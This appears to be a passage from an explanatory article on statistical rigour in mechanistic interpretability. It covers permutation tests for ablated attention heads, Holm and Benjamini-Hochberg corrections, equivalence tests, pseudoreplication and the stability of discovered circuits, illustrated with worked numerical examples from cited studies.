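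An even smaller effect can have a small p-value. In a follow-up, Kadir and Sonntag hid one region of the image from the heads. For one group of heads, hiding the region with the answer lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.001 more than hiding another region did. The largest possible difference was 0.716. All 100 random groups had effects even closer to zero, so the p-value was 0.01.

The comparison can also miss a necessary component, because it only detects components whose removal does unusually large damage. Suppose a layer has ten heads and removing any one of them reduces accuracy to chance. Every head is necessary in the sense of the dependence claim, but removing it does the same damage as removing any of the other nine, so each head has a p-value of 1.

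A high rank also does not show that a component is specific to the task. Huang compared the five heads that mattered most for copying with 1,000 random groups of five, and no random group had as large an effect (p = 0.001). Huang then subtracted each group's effect on arithmetic questions from its effect on copying. The five heads still had a larger difference than most random groups, but the p-value was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger run with 500 examples. The heads clearly matter for copying, but part of their effect may be general disruption. To check for this directly, Kadir and Sonntag blocked groups of heads chosen to be disruptive, including all the heads in three consecutive layers and 400 randomly chosen heads. None of these groups had an effect above 0.025.

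A circuit passes some tests when they fail to reject the null hypothesis, so a pass may only mean that the test had little power. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, but the test used 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often it misses a real dependence. Independence also doesn't guarantee that the damaged network can no longer do the task. If the damaged network had the same high score on every input, that score would be independent of the intact network's, and the circuit would pass even though it wasn't necessary for the task.

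The minimality test has a similar weakness. Suppose removing an edge changes the score more than removing a reference edge does in 88% of cases, just short of the required 90%. With 10,000 reference edges, the edge would almost certainly fail the test and count as unnecessary. With 1,000, the p-value would be about 0.02, which isn't significant after correction for testing ten edges, so the edge would pass. The circuits in small models were tested with 1,000 reference edges, so they faced an easier test than the two in GPT-2.

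### Fresh inputs for the chosen component

Researchers often zero each head in turn and then study the one with the largest drop. Calculating its p-value on the same inputs is circular, because the head with the largest of 144 drops always has the smallest possible p-value, even if all the differences are noise. The size of the drop is misleading too. If no head had any effect and each measurement had a standard error of 0.1 nats, the largest of 144 independent measurements would still average about 0.26 nats.

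Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the component using one set of inputs and testing it on another, as Huang did in the copying experiment. On the new examples, the five heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random groups and 0.051 for random groups from the same layers.

Fresh inputs remove the circularity, but the p-value of 0.001 still doesn't show that the five heads have large effects. In any network, five heads must have the largest effects. If those effects repeat on new inputs, the five will outrank almost every random group, even if all the effects are tiny. When a researcher selects heads by how much damage zeroing them does, the test mainly shows that the ranking repeats. The comparison is more informative when the researcher selects heads by another property, such as where they attend, because it then tests whether that property predicts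 damage. Huang also averaged the effects of zeroing heads one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what zeroing all five together would do.

### Correcting for many tests

A researcher who tests many components will find some small p-values by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$, which keeps the probability of one or more false positives at or below $\alpha$. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Suppose the p-values are 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The Bonferroni cutoff is 0.017, so only the first result is significant. Holm's cutoffs are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so all three are significant.

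Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of random draws a researcher needs. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 groups of heads, so the smallest p-value had to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The lowest p-value that 20 random draws can give is 0.048, and meeting the threshold takes at least 239 draws. With 250 draws, the two best groups each had a p-value of 1/251, which is 0.048 after Holm's correction. The other ten groups had only 20 draws each, so they could not have passed.

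When the component is a single head, drawing more random heads may not help, because the model has a limited number of them. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so even a head that ranks above all the others has a p-value of 1/144, or about 0.007. Testing all 144 heads at the 0.05 level with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.00035. A paired test of the change in loss across inputs doesn't have this limit, but it tests whether removing the head changes the loss on average, not whether the head differs from a typical head.

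Guarding against even one false positive is very strict when there are thousands of candidates. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. At a rate of 10%, a list of 50 important neurons would contain about five mistakes on average. For $m$ tests and a target rate $\alpha$, the Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $i\alpha/m$, and reports the $i$ results with the smallest p-values.

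Researchers have only begun to apply this idea to circuits. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats a circuit search with different pruning thresholds and counts how often each edge appears. It adapts stability selection, a statistical method that can control false discoveries, but a fixed list of thresholds doesn't meet that method's assumptions. The paper therefore presents its score as a measure of robustness without a formal guarantee. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses artificial variables called knockoffs. Each knockoff imitates a real variable's correlations with the other variables but has no additional information about the outcome, so the number of knockoffs that look important indicates how many of the findings are false. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the wider field, still lists multiple-testing methods for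 circuits among the tasks for statisticians.

### A worked design

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, combine most of these precautions. They studied models that take in both video and sound, and hid a six-digit number in a long video, either spoken aloud or shown on a banner for one second. The model then had to answer the question "What is the secret number?" The experiment had these steps:

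1. Score each head by how much attention it pays from the question to the part of the input with the number. Subtract its attention to the same part when the question is uninformative, and select the top 5% of heads.
2. Set aside examples that played no part in the selection.
3. Zero the selected heads' outputs before the output projection, and record the task score $t$ on the new examples.
4. Zero the same number of heads in each layer, drawn at random from outside the selected group. Do this three times and average the scores to get $\bar r$.
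5. Calculate the additional damage, $E = \bar r - t$.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling groups of related examples, with the scores for both kinds of removal kept together, and apply Holm's correction.

Removing the selected heads from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reduced the share of spoken numbers it reported correctly from 98.3% to 0%. After the random removals, the share was 96.9%, so $E$ was 96.9 points. The heads were selected by their attention, not by how much removing them lowered accuracy, so the selection did not guarantee this result. The result strongly supports the claim that the model depends on the group, but it is not strong evidence that the model depends on each head in it.

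Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller group, the heads that ranked among the top 20 for both spoken and displayed numbers. This group had 14 heads in this model and 10 in another, SALMONN Pro 4B. On eight other tasks, such as counting objects and solving visual mathematics problems, removing the group lowered performance by 2.2 to 22.3 points more than removing random heads did. After Holm's correction, the difference was significant on four of the eight tasks in each model. As a second comparison, they removed equally many heads selected for finding images instead of numbers. Removing these had a significant effect on at most one task per model.

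The design's weak point is that it uses only three random removals. They can't give a permutation p-value below 0.25, so the significance tests cover variation between examples but not between random groups. This hardly matters when the scores are 0 and 96.9%, but it matters more when the additional drop is 4.0 points, as in one of the eight tasks, because three other random groups might have had a noticeably different average. Each removal needs only another run of the fixed network, so testing a few hundred random groups would be practical for many models. The researchers could then report the selected group's rank as well as its additional damage.

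## How large the effect is and whether it repeats

Suppose zeroing a component raises a network's loss by 0.002 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the average increase is 2 standard errors above zero and the p-value is 0.046. With 100,000 inputs, it is 6.3 standard errors above zero and the p-value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In both experiments, zeroing the component lowers the typical probability of the right answer by about 0.2% of its value, so the smaller p-value doesn't mean that the component matters more.

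Few components of a trained network have an average effect of exactly zero, so with a large enough test set, a significance test will reject "no effect" for nearly all of them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, notes that with its 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter would be distinguishable from chance.

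A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value because it gives the range of effects compatible with the data. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 0.00004 to 0.004 nats with 10,000 inputs, and from 0.0014 to 0.0026 nats with 100,000. Both intervals exclude zero and show that the effect is tiny. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends reporting the size of the effect first, then its interval and the conditions under which it holds, and the p-value last.

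### A threshold for "necessary"

Before seeing the interval, a researcher can decide how large a drop would justify calling a component necessary, because choosing the threshold afterward could allow either verdict. If the threshold is 0.1 nats, the whole interval has to lie above 0.1, not just above zero. The earlier interval for Huang's copying heads, about 0.2 to 0.6 nats, would pass a threshold of 0.1 but not one of 0.3, though that interval relies on an assumed standard deviation.

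The right threshold for the dependence claim is the smallest drop that matters in practice. For the information claim, the interval for the zeroed network's accuracy has to stay close to chance.

Comparing the average with the threshold without an interval is risky. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of attention heads that carry the answer to a task. A set qualified if copying its outputs from another prompt changed the model's answer accordingly in, for example, more than 90% of cases. When they estimated these rates from 100 prompts without intervals, they accepted 38% of false claims close to the threshold.

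He and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of trials that a reliable verdict needs. For one given set of heads with a true success rate $q$ above 0.9, it is

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}, \qquad D = q\log\frac{q}{0.9} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.1},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false claim and $n$ is the average number of trials. At a 5% risk, confirming that a rate of 95% exceeds 90% takes at least 180 trials on average. If the true rate is 91%, it takes at least 5,200.

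Researchers often check their results during an experiment and stop once the confidence interval clears the threshold. An ordinary 95% interval is not valid when used this way, because each check is another chance of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks.

The more efficient version works like a series of bets. To test whether the average score could be as low as $m$, the researcher starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each score $Y$ by

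$$1 + b\,(Y - m),$$

where $b$ is the size of the bet. If the true average is $m$, the bets are fair, and the money reaches 20 units with a probability of at most 5%. If it does reach 20, the researcher rejects $m$. For instance, if every score is 0.97 and $b$ is 0.5, rejecting an average of 0.90 takes 88 scores and rejecting 0.95 takes about 300.

Asiaee applied this method to GPT-2's name task, copying a circuit's activations into a run on an altered prompt and measuring how much of the correct behaviour returned. A circuit of 13 heads restored 97.2% of it on average. It took 102 prompts to establish that the average was at least 90%, and 357 to establish that it was at least 95%. This experiment tests sufficiency, but the method also works for zeroing if the score has fixed limits, as accuracy does. Asiaee stresses that the interval covers only sampling error and can't show whether the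 chosen score measures the right thing.

### Showing that a component is not needed

A large p-value may only reflect low power, so it can't show that a component is unnecessary. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher sets an equivalence margin $\Delta$, the largest effect that would still be negligible, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true average effect $\mu$ is at least that large:

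$$H_0: |\mu| \ge \Delta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: |\mu| < \Delta .$$

The usual way to show that an effect is negligible is to run two one-sided tests, one against $\mu \le -\Delta$ and the other against $\mu \ge \Delta$, and require both to reject. As *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, at most one of the two hypotheses can be true, so running each test at the 5% level keeps the risk of falsely declaring the effect negligible at or below 5%. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out that the interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses the full 5%.

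Take the component from the start of this section, and suppose the researcher has set a margin of 0.01 nats, or about 1% of the probability of the right answer. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.001. The average of 0.002 is 12 standard errors above −0.01 and 8 below 0.01. Both distances exceed the one-sided cutoff of 1.645, so the effect is negligible by this standard. These are the results if the same average and standard deviation occur at other sample sizes:

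| Inputs | P-value for "no effect" | 90% interval (nats) | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | −0.014 to 0.018 | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | −0.003 to 0.007 | Negligible |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.0004 to 0.0036 | Negligible |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0015 to 0.0025 | Negligible |

With 100 inputs, the ordinary test detects no effect, but a rise of 0.015 nats is still possible. With 10,000 inputs, the effect is both statistically significant and negligible, because the ordinary test checks whether it differs from zero and the other test checks whether it is too small to matter.

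To show only that the network can do without the component, a researcher can drop the test against $-\Delta$, which rules out large improvements, and check that the loss doesn't rise by more than the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

The margin has to come from outside the data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* doesn't choose one and instead reports the smallest margin at which the test would succeed. For the 10,000 inputs above, that would be 0.0036 nats. Such numbers are useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) rightly treats them only as bounds on the effect. They rule out larger effects but don't show that smaller ones are negligible. One bound in that paper was so wide that the paper classed the result as inconclusive.

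A component can also matter a great deal on a few inputs while barely changing the average. A rise of 0.2 nats on 1% of inputs and none on the rest averages 0.002 nats, which could pass the same equivalence test. If the rare inputs are important, they need a separate test. And since backup components can compensate for the one removed, passing the test shows only that the network can do without this component while the others are in place.

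### What counts as one repetition

All these calculations assume that the repetitions are independent. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and treats them as a million experiments. Packets from one run share the same network layout and random seed, so the student has done only one experiment. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication.

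Zeroing experiments have several possible units of repetition, and the choice determines how far the conclusion reaches:

| What the researcher varies | What a repeated drop supports |
|---|---|
| Inputs from one prompt template | This network depends on the component for this wording |
| Prompt templates | This network depends on it for the task in varied wordings |
| Datasets | The dependence extends to other material |
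| Training seeds | Networks trained in this way tend to depend on such a component |

Suppose a researcher writes 10 templates and fills each with 1,000 different sets of names. Zeroing a head raises the loss by 0.02 nats on average. The effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each template, and the true template averages have a standard deviation of 0.05. Treating the 10,000 prompts as independent gives a standard error of about 0.001, so the effect looks overwhelming, at 18 standard errors. But the researcher has only 10 templates, so the standard error for the task in general is

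$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{10} + \frac{0.1^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.016,$$

and the effect is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. More names would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the templates. The simplest correct analysis averages the effect within each template and treats the 10 averages as the data. With a single template, the researcher can't estimate the variation between templates at all.

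The wording of a prompt can greatly affect which circuit is found. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a separate circuit in GPT-2 for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task carried over to other variants in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

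Results can also vary with the training seed. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, a single head was enough to carry the answer to a task, while the smallest set they found in another had five heads, even though the two networks had similar accuracy (99% and 97%). They also trained 30 recurrent networks that all did a task perfectly but needed different numbers of hidden units to carry the key variable. *FlyHack* (2026) studies a model of vision based on the wiring of the fly brain. It found that the model's circuits varied between trained versions even when the wiring was fixed, and concludes that researchers should specify which trained version their claims describe.

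Testing one network can't support a claim about networks in general, however many prompts the researcher runs. If a component proves necessary in all of ten independently trained networks, the true share of training runs in which it is necessary could still be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the share is at least 95% would take 59 networks, with the component necessary in every one. The researcher also needs a rule for finding the corresponding component in each network, such as matching attention heads by where they attend, because its position can change from run to run.

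When a claim is about models, each model should count as one observation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) does this when testing whether two kinds of probe are equivalent. It averages the difference between the probes over training seeds within each of ten models, then runs both one-sided tests on the ten averages.

### How much causal scores and circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effect of a connection varies between inputs. In GPT-2, they replaced the signal on each connection with the signal from an altered prompt and recorded the change in the output. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the mean effect. When they estimated the same effects with edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that uses gradients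 instead of running every replacement, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that average scores are unreliable, but variation between inputs isn't enough to show that. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 1,000 independent inputs has a standard error of only 1.6% of the mean. The variation causes more trouble when a researcher builds a circuit by keeping only the connections that score above a cutoff. Many connections may score close to the cutoff, in which case small errors determine which ones are included.

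Méloux and colleagues found that the circuits varied when they repeated the search on 100 new datasets, each made by resampling the original prompts with replacement. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks, about the same as for two circuits of 25 connections that share 18.

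Méloux and colleagues found a higher average, 0.799, when they paraphrased the prompts, and they suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to resampling. However, they didn't paraphrase the verb agreement task, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Their result also seems to conflict with that of Wu and colleagues, who found nearly separate circuits for different templates. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets.

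Choices in the search procedure had an even larger effect. In one model's circuits for the greater-than task, the overlap fell to 0.086 when the search combined scores by median instead of sum and took replacement signals from altered prompts instead of averages. Each circuit failed to match the full model's answer on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either one.

Some of this instability comes from the search method rather than the network. Wu and colleagues developed a more exact approximation and ran it on four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. The circuits it found overlapped with one another at least as much as those from the standard method, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

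Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers repeat their circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and call a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8. They describe this standard as tentative. A list of "necessary" connections that depends on which prompts were in the dataset would fail, but a circuit could pass and still contain connections that the network doesn't need.

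### Circuits with a stability guarantee

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) require a circuit's components to be stable when the dataset changes. They delete each example with a fixed probability, search for a circuit in what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component in the final circuit only if the results show with high confidence that it would appear in more than 95% of such searches.

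The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let $p$ be the probability of deleting an example, and suppose someone changes $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all the changed examples, and the search sees the same data as before. The change can therefore lower a component's inclusion rate by at most $1 - p^r$. If the rate was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as

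$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

In the main experiments on images, $\tau$ is 0.95 and $p$ is 0.6, so $r$ is 1. Changing one example can lower the rate from 0.95 to no less than 0.55, while changing two could lower it to 0.31. After one change, most searches are therefore guaranteed to include the component, but the rate can fall below 0.95, so a new run on the changed data could leave the component out.

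A guarantee against one changed example is modest, since an ordinary resample omits about 37% of the examples. Anani and colleagues obtained guarantees for up to 59 changes with larger datasets. More impressively, their GPT-2 circuits for the name and greater-than tasks had 58% and 75% fewer connections than the standard method's and still got every answer right. The circuits evidently didn't need the unstable connections to be sufficient on those prompts.

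These experiments test whether a circuit is sufficient, not whether it is necessary. The guarantee also covers only changes to the dataset, so another training seed or search method could still give a different circuit.

### Circuits that matter for every task

An effect can be large and repeat reliably without revealing anything about the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, a question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of components that mattered most. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these lists.

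They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. For comparison, they zeroed a random set of components with the same size and makeup, and also the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit minus the average drop from removing another task's circuit. They ran the whole experiment twice, once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the components and once with single neurons. They also repeated the removals using average values instead of zero.

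| Average result | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's list that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra drop compared with a random set, zeroing | 56% | 49% |
| Extra drop compared with a random set, mean replacement | 59% | 49% |
| Specificity gap, zeroing | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, mean replacement | 1.6 points | 36.1 points |

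The extra drops are percentages of the intact model's accuracy. Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent between examples, and removing them did far more damage than removing random sets. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but only a small part of each example's list of neurons recurred across the task. Choosing zero or the average made little difference, and for circuits of heads and blocks the drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97.

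The comparison with random sets is weaker than it looks for heads and blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for addition contained all 28 of the model's feed-forward blocks, which left none for a random set drawn from outside the circuit. The extra drop in accuracy may therefore show mainly that a language model can't work without its feed-forward blocks. Removing so many blocks could also push accuracy close to its minimum whichever task the circuit came from, which would hide any difference between the circuits.

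The search method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. Circuits that the same method found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while circuits that two methods found for the same task had an index of 0.23. With the second method, the extra drop for heads and blocks was 11% and the specificity gap was 5.4 points.

In a follow-up on the name task, Li and Subramani described one model's activations in terms of learned features. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the most important features for each example separately lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. The features the model depended on changed from one example to the next, so no fixed list of them could be necessary for the whole task.

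### Two reporting standards

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. Predict: derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and test it on networks that played no part in developing it.
2. Intervene: change the mechanism in steps, with controls, and report the size of the effect.
3. Validate: test whether the claim itself holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

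Bugaud tried the procedure on small recurrent networks, testing a claim about activation directions that don't respond to the input. On 300 newly trained networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they covered 92.0% of the positive cases. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet the preregistered thresholds.

This procedure would catch a threshold chosen after seeing the results, and a component that matters in only one trained network. The high rejection rate is a good sign that the tests can fail. But the first stage is practical only if a researcher can train many networks. A researcher studying a single large language model could instead register predictions about new prompts or tasks, but the results would support a claim about that model only.

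Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I1* is easier to meet. A component counts as necessary if removing it reliably degrades the behaviour under at least two replacement methods, measured on at least 30 to 50 prompts with an estimate of the variance. The researcher must report the methods, the score, the size of each drop and the number of prompts. Evidence of necessity alone supports only the verdict "causally suggestive".

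The criterion would catch many cases in which zeroing does damage only because zero is an unusual value. It would miss some, because zeroing and mean replacement can share a fault, as in the earlier $u^2$ example. Mechanistic Validity's stricter standard, which also includes resampling, would expose that error.

The criterion sets no minimum size for the drop, so an effect of 0.002 nats could pass with enough prompts. With only 50 prompts and a standard deviation of 1 nat, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if the true effect were at least about 0.4 nats. The criterion also allows all the prompts to come from one template and all the results from one network.

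The circuits of heads and blocks in Li and Subramani's study would mostly pass this criterion because their effects were large under two replacement methods. They would fail the specificity test in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3*, which also requires sufficiency, consistency and a reliability of 0.7. According to Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*, no published work on the mechanisms of neural networks has yet reached the framework's highest verdict.

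Neither standard requires the researcher to retrain the network without the component, so neither tests the design claim.
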